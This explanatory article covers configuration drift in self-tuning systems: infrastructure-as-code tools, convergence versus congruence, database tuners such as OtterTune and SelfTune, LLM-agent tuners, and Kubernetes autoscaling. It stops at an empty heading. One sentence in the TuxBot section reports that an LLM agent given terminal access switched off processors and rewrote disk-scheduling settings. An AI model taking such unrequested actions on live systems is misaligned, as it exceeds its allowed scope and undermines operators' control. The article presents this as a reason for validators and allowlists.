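# How self-tuning systems drift from their documented configuration

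## What is configuration drift?

Configuration drift is a difference that arises, during or after deployment, between the configuration people have declared for a computer system and the one it is running. It can affect any system that someone can change without updating its written description, such as a database, a cloud service, a network or the cooling plant of a data centre.

The familiar cause of configuration drift is an administrator who changes a machine by hand without recording it, but software increasingly makes the changes. A controller is any software that changes a running system without asking a person each time. One kind of controller, the tuner, chooses settings by measuring or predicting their effect on an objective, a quantity it tries to raise or lower, such as the number of queries a database answers per second. An LLM agent, a large language model that can run commands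 and act on their results, can also be a controller.

A setting is one adjustable value of a system, such as cache size or the number of servers (called a knob in database papers). The configuration is all of a system's settings. The documented design is what people have written about how the system should be set up, including their reasons and assumptions. The declared state is the configuration in the machine-readable files that are meant to be authoritative. The actual state is the configuration in force on the running system at a given moment.

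Suppose an online shop runs its database on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. The design document sets the database's cache at 8 gigabytes, because a nightly reporting job needs most of the rest. In spring the team moves the reporting job to another machine and raises the cache to 12 gigabytes in the configuration file, but nobody updates the design document. In November, during a sale, an engineer raises the cache on the live machine to 16 gigabytes. The cache size is now 8 gigabytes in the documented design, 12 in the declared state and 16 in the actual state.

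Only the gap between 12 and 16 is configuration drift. The engineer's edit was an out-of-band change, meaning a change to the running system that bypasses the declared files. The gap between 8 and 12 exists because the design document is out of date, and a program that compares files with machines will not find it. One matching setting also doesn't prove that the whole configuration matches. If the engineer also raised the connection limit that night, resetting the cache to 12 would still leave the machine different from its files. And if the team had moved the reporting job but left the cache at 8 everywhere, all three figures would agree even though the reason in the design document was no longer true.

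Most definitions of drift in the literature are close to this one. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) describes it as the divergence between declared and deployed infrastructure. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) adds that drift can begin during deployment. In its example, a fault at the cloud provider causes a web server to be created without the firewall rules in its description, but the deployment tool still reports success. The system differs from its files from the start, even though nobody has changed anything by hand.

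Figures for how common drift is deserve some caution. Bhagvanthakur repeats the claim that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week, but the number comes from a 2024 report by Firefly, a company that sells tools for managing drift.

### Infrastructure as code and Terraform

Infrastructure as code means describing infrastructure in version-controlled files, which a tool uses to build it. To create a server, an engineer writes a short block of text giving its type, operating system image and firewall rules, rather than clicking through the cloud provider's web console. The tool then makes the necessary requests to the provider. The leading tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts Terraform's market share at 62 percent, a figure that comes from Firefly.

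Terraform works with three representations of the same infrastructure. Engineers write the declared state in configuration files (.tf). Terraform keeps a state file (.tfstate), which lists the resources it manages and their attributes as it last found them. The cloud provider holds the remote state and returns it one resource at a time.

HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives several reasons for keeping the state file. The main one is that Terraform needs a record of which real object each block of text in the configuration files refers to. An engineer may call a server "foo" in the files while the provider identifies it only by an ID such as i-abcd1234. Early prototypes tried to do without a state file by attaching labels to the objects themselves, but not every resource or provider supports labels. Terraform also uses the state file for deletion. When an engineer removes a server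 from the configuration files, its entry remains in the state file, so Terraform can work out that it should destroy the server, and in what order relative to the things around it.

According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, "plan" first reads the current condition of the objects Terraform already manages to bring its state data up to date. It then compares the configuration files with that data and proposes actions that would make the real objects match the files, but does not carry them out. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that the "apply" command normally makes a fresh plan, asks the user to confirm it (unless told to skip that step) and then makes the changes through the provider's programming interface.

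Terraform may undo an out-of-band change because its files define the goal. Any difference in a managed setting is therefore corrected in the cloud, however good the reason for it. HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* gives an example. Terraform creates a server with a security group, a set of firewall rules, that admits remote logins on port 22. The user then uses Amazon's command-line tool to create a second security group, which admits traffic on port 8080, and replaces the server's first group with it. An ordinary plan at this point would propose restoring the first group, and applying that plan would close port 8080 again.

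The tutorial avoids that outcome with a "refresh-only" plan, which updates the state file to match the cloud and changes nothing else. The configuration files still describe the old arrangement, so the user must also add the new group to them, link the new entry to the existing object and run apply. The server then has both groups.

HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* defines resource drift as a mismatch between the resources and the state file, whereas Yang and colleagues compare the live infrastructure with the configuration files. By HashiCorp's definition, the drift in the tutorial ends once the state file is updated to match the resources. By Yang and colleagues' definition, which is more useful to anyone who relies on the configuration files, it lasts until someone changes those files or the infrastructure. Either change counts as reconciliation, which means bringing declared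 and actual state back into agreement. The team has to decide whether to accept the new value by updating the files or reject it by changing the infrastructure back.

Terraform can only correct changes to resources it manages. Providers offer no single view of everything a customer is running, and a tool can't query a virtual machine unless it already has a record of it. If an engineer uses the web console to edit a managed resource and create a new subnet, the next apply will reverse the edit but neither report nor remove the subnet. Teams in large organisations sometimes switch off the check on managed resources too, because each request takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit the number of requests. Terraform then assumes the state file is accurate and ignores outside changes even to the resources it manages.

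### Why people bypass the files

Engineers make changes by hand even though the tool may reverse them. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, drew on interviews with a major cloud provider for their paper on NSYNC, a system that writes such changes back into the files. They describe three situations in which engineers make manual changes.

The first is an emergency. When a service is failing, engineers apply the quickest fix they have, often through an automated procedure that calls the provider directly. Afterwards, nobody copies the fix into the files.

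Performance experiments have a similar result for a different reason. An engineer looking for the best scaling factor may try many values, and going through the files would mean writing and deploying code for every trial, where a dashboard needs one click. Drift remains if the engineer finds a good value and leaves it only on the live system. (An automatic tuner that works on a live system runs the same kind of experiment, without the engineer.)

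Debugging can also cause drift. Engineers turn on extra logging or tracing, or set up a temporary dashboard, to see what a live system is doing. Infrastructure as code helps little with live diagnosis, so they make these changes directly, and some remain after the investigation ends.

Yang and colleagues call all of these changes valid. They present the changes as representative situations and do not count how often each occurs, so the interviews do not establish which is the largest source of drift. Even trivial changes carry an incentive to bypass the code. Adding a label to a server takes one request to the provider, while doing it properly means finding the right module in what may be a large codebase and editing it in the right place.

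Drift burdens the team that maintains the files. They can't immediately see when or why a change happened, and may not be able to tell a temporary resource from one that customers now depend on. Providers' audit logs help establish when a change happened, because they record it however the engineer made it. The reason is harder to find because a reader has to infer it from the logged requests. The logs are also long, can list events out of order, and include resources that someone created and soon deleted.

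### CFEngine and the three conditions

The idea of holding machines to a written description is older than the commercial cloud. Mark Burgess developed CFEngine for this purpose in the 1990s, and the GNU free-software project lists a University of Oslo report on it from 1993. Administrators describe how their machines should be configured, and CFEngine repeatedly checks each machine against the description and corrects any differences.

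In *Testable System Administration*, Burgess compares specifying a system's desired state to using satellite navigation. The driver enters a destination rather than a list of turns, because a closed road would make the list useless. In one of his examples, an administrator's policy requires the list of modules in a web server's configuration file to include PHP and exclude a certain insecure module. CFEngine corrects the list if it is wrong and leaves the rest of the file alone. Running it again changes nothing, but if someone puts the insecure module back, the next run removes it. Burgess called this convergent maintenance.

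The method works without any knowledge of how the machine started out, but the description covers only part of the machine. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) focuses on this weakness and sorts all methods of managing computers into three categories.

Under divergence, machines move away from any intended baseline. As a quick test, Traugott and Brown suggest asking how staff make changes on live machines, how the same changes get into the build for new machines, and how they reach machines that were switched off at the time. Different answers are a sign of divergence. Manual changes are one cause. Another, more relevant to self-tuning systems, is two independent automatic agents changing the same machine.

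Convergence means moving machines towards a baseline, and Traugott and Brown considered CFEngine the best tool for this. By their definition, a converging system still differs somewhat from its baseline. Some files always lie outside the tool's control, nobody can predict whether a future change will depend on them, and staff never know whether the process is complete.

Congruence is complete compliance with a baseline that fully describes the machine. The test is how the staff would rebuild their oldest and most complex machine if it were destroyed. If they could replay years of administration in an hour, unattended, and restore only the users' data from backup, the system is probably congruent. Traugott and Brown would achieve congruence by recording every change to each machine in a journal and replaying the changes in their original order, since an earlier change can affect the outcome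 of a later one. They treat any departure from the baseline as a failure of code, procedure or security, and usually as grounds for a rebuild. By that standard, a tuner breaks congruence if it alters a machine without recording the change in the journal, even if the machine then runs faster.

Traugott and Brown's own tool, isconf, worked this way, and their claim that congruence costs least rests largely on their own experience and calculations. Burgess doubted the premise, arguing that the smallest unexpected change breaks a recipe that assumes a known starting point, and that administrators should stop believing that computers are fully deterministic. Traugott and Brown did accept that convergent tools are better at self-repair, and Burgess acknowledged that his method applies only partially to real systems, because software packages link parts that ought to be independent.

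Convergent tools can still leave software on a machine that no current file mentions. Zwinger (2026), in *Nix*, gives the example of Ansible, a widely used tool of this type. If administrators list a package in the configuration, Ansible installs it. If they later delete the entry, the package stays on the machine unless they write an explicit instruction to remove it. Terraform handles the equivalent case because its state file still has an entry for the deleted resource.

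Zwinger's example of a congruent system is NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds the whole system configuration from a description and keeps earlier builds. Users can roll back to an earlier configuration by selecting an older build when the machine starts. The original paper, *Purely Functional System Configuration Management*, applies the method to the static parts of a configuration, such as software packages, configuration files and control scripts, which do not include a cache size that a tuner changes in the memory of a running database.

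### Unrecorded settings and unexplained settings

Much of the work on configuration drift aims to make configuration files match the running system. This solves the problem of unrecorded settings, whose current values appear in no authoritative file. It can still leave recorded settings whose values no one can explain.

The two can occur separately. On the night of the sale, the engineer in the example knew exactly why the cache went up to 16 gigabytes, but no file contained the number. Suppose a colleague finds the discrepancy a month later and removes the drift by copying 16 into the configuration file. If the engineer has since left, nobody knows whether 16 was a careful choice or a guess, or whether it is safe to lower it when the shop moves to a smaller machine.

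In HashiCorp's tutorial, the user writes the new security group into the files with the description "allow 8080", which repeats what the rule does but omits who needs the port open. Traugott and Brown noticed the same difficulty in 2002. They observed that an administrator could strip the comments from a configuration file without affecting the machine's current operation, and that the loss might only matter two years later, when someone had to understand the file to design a change.

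Automatic tuning makes the distinction more important. A tuner could write every value it chooses into the declared files, with a date and a measurement, and so produce no drift. An engineer reading the record would learn that a value scored well against the objective on that date, but might still not learn why it worked or under what conditions it would stop working.

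## How do automatic tuners choose settings?

An automatic tuner tries a configuration, measures how well the system runs, and uses the result to decide what to try next. It has to experiment because the best value of a setting depends on the hardware and the work the system is doing. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the database PostgreSQL. Its documentation recommends a value of 4.0 for a setting that represents how slow it is to read data from a random place on disk, a figure that dates from the era of spinning hard disks. On machines with solid-state drives, lowering the value to 1.0 raised throughput by a factor of 1.4 when the workload was mainly writes, but cut it by 24 percent when the workload was mainly reads.

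Settings also affect one another. Lin and colleagues tested all 55 pairs of 11 influential PostgreSQL settings and found a marked interaction in 33, although they ran each combination only once. An engineer who tunes one setting at a time can miss the best combination, but a database with hundreds of settings has too many combinations to test all of them.

### The tuning loop

Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, describe the loop in OtterTune, a database tuning service. OtterTune has two parts. One works next to the database, where it takes measurements and applies changes. The other, the tuning manager, stores past results and decides what to try. A person starts the session by choosing the objective, and the loop then runs as follows:

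1. The database runs its workload with the current configuration.
2. OtterTune reads the database's performance metrics and settings.
3. It sends them to the tuning manager.
4. The tuning manager adds them to its store of results and updates its model of how settings affect performance.
5. The model proposes a new configuration.
6. OtterTune applies the new configuration, and the loop starts again.

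The loop continues until the user is satisfied with the improvement.

OtterTune can narrow the search by ranking the settings. It uses Lasso, a statistical method that predicts performance from the settings but penalizes each one it uses. At first the penalty is so high that the prediction uses none of them. As OtterTune lowers the penalty, settings enter the prediction one after another, and it ranks the earliest as the most important. OtterTune can also find the most similar workload it has tuned before and add that workload's results to the model, so a new session doesn't start from nothing.

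Some settings that a tuner proposes don't work at all. Oracle's database, for example, will not start if its cache is larger than the machine's memory. OtterTune records such a trial as twice as bad as the worst result so far, instead of discarding it, so that its model learns to avoid those settings.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a way of finding the best point of an unknown function with few measurements. Many tuners, including the original OtterTune, combine it with a model called a Gaussian process.

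A Gaussian process starts with a large family of curves that might describe how performance depends on the settings. Each measurement makes the curves that pass far from it less plausible. The model's prediction for an untried configuration is the average of the curves there, weighted by how plausible they are, and its uncertainty is how widely they spread. The uncertainty is small near configurations the tuner has measured, where the plausible curves nearly agree, and large far from any measurement.

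The tuner then needs a rule for choosing the next trial. OtterTune adds the uncertainty to the prediction and looks for the configuration with the highest total. Suppose the online shop lets a tuner set its database cache, and after a few trials the model gives these figures, in queries per second:

| Cache size | Predicted throughput | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 100 | 2 | 102 |
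| 16 GB | 108 | 3 | 111 |
| 24 GB | 105 | 10 | 115 |

The tuner picks a 24 GB cache, although the model predicts that 16 GB would be faster. The model's predictions for large caches are uncertain, so 24 GB might be much faster than predicted, and a trial would show whether it is.

The choice depends on how much weight the rule gives to uncertainty. If the tuner multiplied the uncertainty by 0.2 before adding it, 16 GB would score 108.6 and 24 GB only 107, so the tuner would pick 16 GB. A higher weight favours exploration (trials that improve the model) over exploitation (using settings the model already predicts will work). OtterTune adjusts the weight to control the balance between the two.

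Suppose the trial at 24 GB measures only 101 queries per second. The model's prediction for 24 GB falls and becomes much less uncertain, and the tuner probably tries 16 GB next. An engineer who looked at the database during the trial would have seen a 24 GB cache but no sign in the number that it was a trial. A live setting may therefore be an experiment rather than the tuner's best estimate of what works. If the engineer copied the 24 GB value into the configuration files to remove the drift, the shop would keep a setting that the tuner was about to replace.

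### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards how to act. A reinforcement-learning tuner can learn a policy, a rule that takes the system's current condition and returns settings for it. OtterTune's version comes from an earlier tuner, CDBTune, and uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic.

The actor reads the database's metrics and proposes a value for each setting. The critic estimates the reward from the same metrics and the proposal. After the trial, the tuner calculates the actual reward by comparing the new performance with the previous and initial performance. It uses the actual reward to correct the critic's estimate, then adjusts the actor towards proposals that the critic rates more highly. It also keeps a memory of past trials and trains most on those where the critic's predictions were least accurate.

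This kind of tuner explores by adding random noise to the actor's proposals. If the actor proposes a 16 GB cache, the database might run with 17.3 GB. The only purpose of the extra 1.3 GB is to test a value the actor would not have chosen.

### Test machines and live systems

Offline tuning runs the trials on test machines, usually by replaying a recording of real queries or running a benchmark (a standard artificial workload). Online tuning runs them in production, on the system customers use.

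A bad trial does little harm offline, but on a live system customers would have to wait through it. Van Aken and colleagues replayed ten minutes of recorded queries and cancelled any replay that ran for more than 45 minutes. They cancelled 1.8 percent of replays for configurations chosen with the Gaussian process and 32.4 percent for those chosen by a form of random sampling.

The best settings can also change during online tuning. Karthikeyan, Natarajan and colleagues (2023) argue in *SelfTune* that Bayesian optimisation suits offline work because it searches for the best point of a fixed function. In production, the relation between settings and performance changes with the time of day and the mix of work, so two trials on different days may differ for reasons unrelated to the settings. Offline tuning avoids this by replaying the same recorded queries every time, but the quality of its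 result depends on how closely those queries match the live system's later work.

### The Société Générale study

In 2020, Van Aken and colleagues tested OtterTune at the French bank Société Générale. Earlier studies had mostly used open-source databases and simple benchmarks, which make automatic tuning look more impressive than it is. On one common benchmark, following the manual for just two settings gave 75 to 95 percent of the performance that machine learning achieved. The bank's test was harder because it used a commercial Oracle database, a real workload and a configuration that skilled administrators had already tuned.

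The database belonged to an internal application for tracking IT problems and took up about 1.1 terabytes. The researchers made five copies of it, recorded two hours of real queries and replayed a ten-minute segment in every trial. Before each replay they restarted the database and restored its original data. The tuners tried to reduce Oracle's measure of the total time the database spends processing user requests.

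Each session had 150 iterations and took three to five days. The researchers ran three sessions for each algorithm and each set of conditions. Because performance varied between machines, they then ran every winning configuration three times on each of three machines, alongside the bank's own configuration.

The best result, a 45 percent improvement over the bank's configuration, came from a version of OtterTune that replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and tuned ten settings that an administrator had selected. An improved actor-critic tuner reached 43 percent. Giving the tuners more settings did not help within 150 iterations. With 40 settings, the best algorithms achieved 40 percent and the original actor-critic tuner only 18 percent.

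Much of the gain seems to have come from a few settings. The researchers found that three mattered most: the sizes of two caches and the version of Oracle's query-planning features. The bank had set the main cache to 4 gigabytes, while the best configurations used 20 to 30. Even random sampling improved performance by more than 35 percent when it varied only ten settings, though the researchers could not explain part of the gain from one of its configurations.

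The tuners did less well when the researchers trained them on a different workload, a standard benchmark, before giving them 20 iterations on the bank's workload. The improvements ranged from 3 to 23 percent. None of the tuners changed the two cache sizes, probably because the benchmark used too little data to benefit from larger caches.

All the trials ran on copies of the database, so the 45 percent figure applies to replayed queries, not the bank's live service. The study does show that a tuner could beat a professionally tuned configuration on a realistic workload, though this took several days of machine time and required cloning a large database.

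### Tuning in production at Microsoft

Karthikeyan and colleagues built SelfTune to tune systems while they are in use. Its main deployment was on a Microsoft scheduler that runs background jobs, such as indexing and data analysis, on the machines that also serve email and documents. The scheduler regularly checks each machine's processor, memory, disk and network. If all of them have spare capacity, it raises the limit on simultaneous background jobs by one. If any of them is overloaded, it halves the limit.

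SelfTune could change only one setting in this deployment, the interval between those checks. It tuned the interval separately on every machine and updated it once a day. One of its objectives was the grant ratio, the share of submitted jobs that the scheduler accepted.

SelfTune uses a simpler method than an actor and a critic. It stores a central value for the setting but runs the machine a fixed distance above or below it, chosen at random. It then moves the central value in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the reward. Suppose the central value is 10 minutes, the distance is 1 minute, and the tuner moves the central value by half the reward. On the first day, the machine runs at 11 minutes and the grant ratio is 0.8, so the central value rises by 0.4 to 10.4. The next day, it runs at 9.4 minutes and the ratio is 0.6, so the central value falls by 0.3 to 10.1. Over many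 days, the central value moves in the direction that gives better results.

Under the mathematical theory, the distance should shrink towards zero over time. Karthikeyan and colleagues kept it fixed so that SelfTune would continue to adapt. The interval a machine used was therefore always a trial value, even after months of tuning.

SelfTune had no separate step to check whether a proposed value was sensible. Developers could specify a permitted range, and the team limited the risk by starting with a few hundred servers and expanding gradually. The team also compared the tuned machines with a control group in the same cluster, because utilisation changed too much from week to week for a before-and-after comparison.

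In one cluster, the median grant ratio was 178 percent higher on the tuned machines, largely because the existing 20-minute interval was obsolete. In two larger clusters, it rose by 37 and 18 percent. In a separate test on half of a 750-machine cluster, SelfTune increased completed background jobs by up to 17 percent. The advantage disappeared when the team switched SelfTune off, which is good evidence that the tuning caused the gain. From January 2022, Microsoft used SelfTune on all the scheduler's North American clusters, which contained tens of thousands of machines.

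A design document could not have described the interval with a single number, because it varied between clusters and between machines in the same cluster. The median settled at about 6 minutes in the first cluster, 10 minutes in the second and 2.6 seconds in the third. In the second cluster, a quarter of the machines had intervals of about 5 minutes or less, and another quarter had intervals of more than 15 minutes.

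*OPPerTune* (Somashekar, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) extended SelfTune's approach to applications with many kinds of settings. As well as the numeric settings that SelfTune handled, it can choose between named options, such as different rules for removing old data from a cache. It gives each combination of options a probability and raises that probability when the combination produces a good reward. It still makes some choices purely at random so that it keeps trying other combinations.

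OPPerTune can also decide which jobs should share settings. It learns a small decision tree that sorts jobs by conditions such as whether they run in a certain cluster or whether requests exceed 1,000 per second. OPPerTune tunes a separate group of settings for each path through the tree. The value a job receives therefore depends on both past rewards and how the tree has classified the job.

Operators specify which settings OPPerTune may change and within what ranges. They can also mark changes that require a restart, which OPPerTune can save for scheduled maintenance. Like SelfTune, OPPerTune applies a configuration and then evaluates it by the reward received.

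Somashekar and colleagues used OPPerTune on two Microsoft production clusters that prepare data and train machine-learning models. It tuned seven settings for each job, including memory and the number of processor cores. A job that requests more resources waits longer for them to become free, so choosing the maximum would not have worked.

After two weeks of tuning with OPPerTune, the team measured a week of real work. In the first cluster, the average experiment took 39 minutes, compared with 106 under the original settings and 42 under rules that the developers had refined over several months. In the second, it took 33 minutes, compared with 37 under the original settings and 34 under the developers' rules. OPPerTune slightly beat the experts in the first cluster and roughly matched them in the second. The paper's more prominent claim, that OPPerTune cut the response time of the slowest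 requests by more than 50 percent, comes from a benchmark application that imitates a social network.

### LLM agents

The tuners described so far treat a setting as a number or a label with no meaning, so they can choose values that make no sense together. In *TuxBot*, Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used MLOS, an existing tuner based on Bayesian optimisation, to adjust the Linux operating system beneath a busy caching service. In one trial, MLOS set the processor's minimum speed above its maximum. In another, each value was valid but the combination was badly suited to the workload, and the time within which 99 percent of requests were answered rose from 1.4 to more than 64 milliseconds.

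TuxBot uses large language models to choose settings, since they can use the settings' names and descriptions as well as the measurements. A fast model proposes a change every few seconds, and a slower, more capable one periodically revises the strategy. TuxBot may change up to 41 Linux settings in areas such as processor scheduling, power, memory and networking.

TuxBot's model cannot run commands itself. It fills in a structured reply with the changes it proposes and a short justification. A conventional program checks that each setting is on the approved list and each value is allowed, then makes the change. If the change fails, the previous configuration stays in force. TuxBot restores the original settings when the session ends. In an experiment where Liargkovas and colleagues gave an agent access to a terminal, the agent switched off processors and rewrote disk-scheduling settings.

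Liargkovas and colleagues tested TuxBot on 13 benchmark workloads, using test machines that ran one workload at a time. TuxBot improved average performance by 72.5 percent over Linux's default settings, while MLOS, its strongest conventional rival, reduced it by 31.9 percent. They base their claim that TuxBot beats MLOS by 153 percent on these two results.

Much of that difference comes from two workloads on which the rival tuners collapsed. Without them, TuxBot improved performance by 87 percent and MLOS by 51 percent, so performance was about 24 percent higher with TuxBot. The comparison also favours TuxBot because it had stopped making changes by then, whereas MLOS was still experimenting. But avoiding collapse is an advantage on a live system. TuxBot was also less disruptive on the remaining workloads. During tuning, its performance fell below the default in about 17 percent of measurement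 periods, compared with 29 percent for MLOS.

*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) lets a language model change nearly all the adjustable settings of a MySQL or PostgreSQL database, as well as those of the operating system beneath it. The model looks for the current bottleneck, such as slow disk writes, and proposes changes to relieve it. When database settings bring no further gains, it moves on to the operating system.

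Before AgenticDB applies a proposal, a validator with fixed rules checks it for settings that do not exist, values that exceed the hardware's limits and known conflicts. In one case, the model proposed a weaker rule for keeping simultaneous transactions separate. MySQL supports that option, but the validator rejected it because it would have changed what the benchmark was testing. After applying a change, AgenticDB confirms that it has taken effect. If something fails, AgenticDB repairs the configuration or restores the last safe one. It needed this recovery step when two incompatible settings passed the validator and prevented PostgreSQL from restarting.

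Yang, Wang and colleagues tested AgenticDB on eight benchmark workloads, all on one server. It outperformed the best rival on each workload by an average of 118.1 percent, but the measure makes the gains look large. For seven workloads, the score was throughput divided by the response time that 95 percent of requests stay within. If throughput rises by half and response time falls by a third, that score goes up by 125 percent. On the eighth workload, scored by the time needed to finish a set of queries, AgenticDB was 5.7 percent faster than the best rival.

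SysInsight, described in *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses the database's source code to choose settings. A program first traces which parts of MySQL's code each setting controls. A language model then reads those parts and suggests when to raise or lower the setting. SysInsight tests the suggestions in experiments and turns those that work into rules. One rule is to enlarge the cache by 16 to 50 percent of the machine's memory when MySQL spends more than 16 percent of its time looking for free space in the cache. The rule has a confidence score of 0.87, which means that the change improved performance in 87 percent of the recorded cases in which SysInsight made it under those conditions.

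SysInsight is allowed to change 44 MySQL settings. Its main safeguard is its record of what has worked, which it updates after every trial, but it also tries suggestions that have not yet become rules. On three benchmarks, it found configurations that performed 19.9 percent better on average than those of GPTuner, a tuner that relies on manuals, and it needed about a seventh as many trials. On two of the benchmarks, only one of the configurations it tried was worse than MySQL's default.

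The published tests of TuxBot, AgenticDB and SysInsight all used benchmarks, so they offer less evidence about production than the Microsoft deployments do. Zhang and colleagues started from MySQL's default settings and expect smaller gains where administrators have already tuned the database. TuxBot's improvement over the Linux defaults may also be smaller on systems that are already tuned.

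## How does the running system come to differ from its documents?

A tuner can work by writing only to the running system, without changing the files that declare the configuration. Unless someone adds a step that copies the chosen values into those files, every change the tuner makes to a live system is out-of-band.

Recording a tuner's changes in the configuration files is awkward because a change to the files usually needs a review and a deployment, while TuxBot's fast model proposes new settings every few seconds. Tuners keep their own record of what they have tried, but the tool that rebuilds the system from its files does not read that record.

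The deployment tool and the tuner can also undo each other's work. Suppose the shop's file sets the database cache at 12 gigabytes and the tuner raises it to 20. The next routine deployment resets it to 12. If the tuner doesn't check which value is in force, it will record the performance at 12 gigabytes as the result for 20. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023) describes the same risk in mobile networks, where a control program may incorrectly estimate the effect of its change if another program has overridden that change.

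### Settings that the files leave to a controller

Sometimes engineers leave a value out of the files so that a controller can choose it. The standard example comes from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications on a group of machines called a cluster. An engineer describes an application in a file called a manifest, which can include the number of identical copies to run. Kubernetes starts or stops copies until that many are running.

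Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes a controller, the autoscaler, that changes this number as the load changes. Every 15 seconds by default, it compares a measurement, such as processor use, with a target and calculates:

new number of copies = current number × (measured value ÷ target value), rounded up

If four copies are running at 90 percent of their processor allowance and the target is 60 percent, the autoscaler raises the number to six. By default it does nothing if the measurement is within 10 percent of the target. When removing copies, it goes no lower than the highest number it calculated in the past five minutes. The number of copies therefore depends on recent load as well as current load.

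If the manifest still sets the number of copies to four, anyone who applies it resets the number to four, and the autoscaler has to adjust it again. The Kubernetes documentation therefore recommends deleting the number from the manifest. But deleting it carelessly can cut the application to a single copy, because the default is one.

The safe order depends on which tool or controller owns the field. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, the cluster records what manages each field. When an engineer creates an application with three copies, the engineer's tool owns the number. Ownership passes to the autoscaler the first time it changes the number. If the engineer then uses server-side apply with the old manifest, Kubernetes rejects the request and reports a conflict. The engineer can force the old number through, drop it from the manifest, or copy the live number into the manifest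 and share ownership. The simplest way to hand over the field is to leave the number in the manifest until this conflict appears, then delete it.

The ownership record includes the owner's name, the type of operation and the time, but not the previous value or the reason for the change. It also offers limited protection against overwriting, because an ordinary update always succeeds and takes ownership of the field. The Kubernetes documentation also strongly recommends that controllers force their changes through on objects they manage, since a controller may be unable to resolve a conflict.

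After the handover, the files no longer specify how many copies to run. They can still contain the autoscaler's settings, such as a minimum of 1 copy, a maximum of 10 and a target of 50 percent processor use. Strictly speaking, a change in the number of copies is not configuration drift, because the files declare no number for it to differ from. A tool that compares the manifest with the cluster will find nothing wrong whether 2 copies are running or 10.

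Many teams compare the running system with its documented configuration using Argo CD, a program that keeps a Kubernetes cluster in line with files stored in Git, a version-control system. Argo CD's *Best Practices* advises teams to leave the number of copies of an application out of Git when an autoscaler controls that number. Teams that keep the number in Git can set Argo CD to ignore it.

Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* describes two ways to leave fields out of the comparison between the running system and its documented configuration. A team can name the field to ignore, or name a controller, in which case Argo CD ignores every field that controller owns. A controller owns any field it was the last to change, so Argo CD will also ignore other fields the controller changes later, even if it changes them by mistake.

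By default, these rules affect only the comparison. Argo CD's *Sync Options* explains that Argo CD still sends the number from Git when it next applies the files. Argo CD can therefore report that the files and the cluster match, then cut 11 copies to 4 the next time someone deploys an unrelated change. Another option makes Argo CD keep the live number, but only if the application already exists. A rebuild has no live number to keep, so Argo CD applies the one in Git.

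Field ownership does not prevent this. Argo CD normally applies files by an older method that has no ownership check, and if a team switches it to the newer method, it overrides the check. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes a support case in which the autoscaler's minimum was two copies but Argo CD kept resetting the number to one. The cluster kept creating and terminating copies, and the autoscaler reported no errors.

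### Trial settings and temporary resources

A tuner tries many temporary values, and some may remain after the experiment ends. TuxBot restores the original settings when a session ends, but a tuner that crashes mid-trial could leave the trial value in place. SelfTune always runs a machine at a value slightly above or below a central value. If an engineer switches SelfTune off when the central value is 10 minutes and the distance from it is 1 minute, the machine stays at 9 or 11 minutes unless the shutdown procedure sets it to 10.

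Tuning can leave behind whole resources as well as settings. The Société Générale researchers made five copies of a 1.1-terabyte database for their trials. If an automatic service made such copies in a cloud account and failed to delete one, Terraform would not report it. Some commercial tools look for leftover resources by scanning the whole account. According to Yang and colleagues, this requires constant requests across every region and resource type, and can exceed the provider's limits.

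Designers can make temporary items remove themselves. Kubernetes has a second procedure for handing control of the number of copies to the autoscaler, in which the engineer creates a temporary owner for the field that stores the number. Kubernetes deletes this owner once the autoscaler sets a new number.

### One documented value becomes many

A document usually gives one value for a setting, but a tuner may choose a different one for each machine, region or hour. SelfTune, for example, chose values for individual machines at Microsoft. If a tuner updated a setting daily on each of tens of thousands of machines, a file could list every value, but it would be out of date the next day.

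Microsoft's *Using AI for tiered cloud platform operation* explains why some of these decisions have to stay on the individual server. Controllers that share out processor time, memory or power must react quickly, and their measurements may be too detailed and bulky to send elsewhere. Microsoft's researchers built SOL, a framework for such learning controllers. One of these controllers decides when to run a processor above its normal speed, and in their experiments it achieved nearly the best possible performance at about half the power.

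A design document for such a controller can state the permitted range of speeds and the conditions for raising them, but finding out how fast a particular server ran at a particular time requires a log. Microsoft suggests that learning controllers could also determine which measurements each server records and how often. There would then be more evidence for some servers than for others.

### Repairs by LLM agents

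An LLM agent with access to a live system can fix a fault with a single command. In *Agentic AI is reintroducing ClickOps*, Dortort gives the example of an agent that detects high processor use and runs a command setting an application to five copies. The command changes the cluster but not the manifest. The agent may log a reason, such as processor use having stayed above 80 percent.

That log is useful because it contains both a value and a reason, which is more than people record for many of their own changes. But an engineer can't rebuild the system from it alone. Each command describes a change to whatever was there before, so the log would have to be as complete and as strictly ordered as Traugott and Brown's journal, and an agent's log isn't unless someone designs it to be.

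Dortort's article is an opinion piece, and its example is hypothetical. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*. They reviewed existing repair agents and found that they typically start every incident from scratch and discard their working context afterwards. What the agent learned about the fault is then lost, even if the repair remains.

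Li and colleagues also show that an agent can leave a better record. Their system, SDO, runs applications on Kubernetes and makes repairs by committing changes to the application's repository. After each repair, it writes a playbook on how to recognise and fix that kind of fault, and a small program that detects it. Engineers can read and edit both. In tests on 11 open-source applications, these records cut the time SDO took to resolve recurring faults by 52 percent. The playbooks leave out details specific to one incident so that SDO can reuse them, so a playbook may explain a type of repair but not why a particular setting has its exact value.

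### What a rebuild restores

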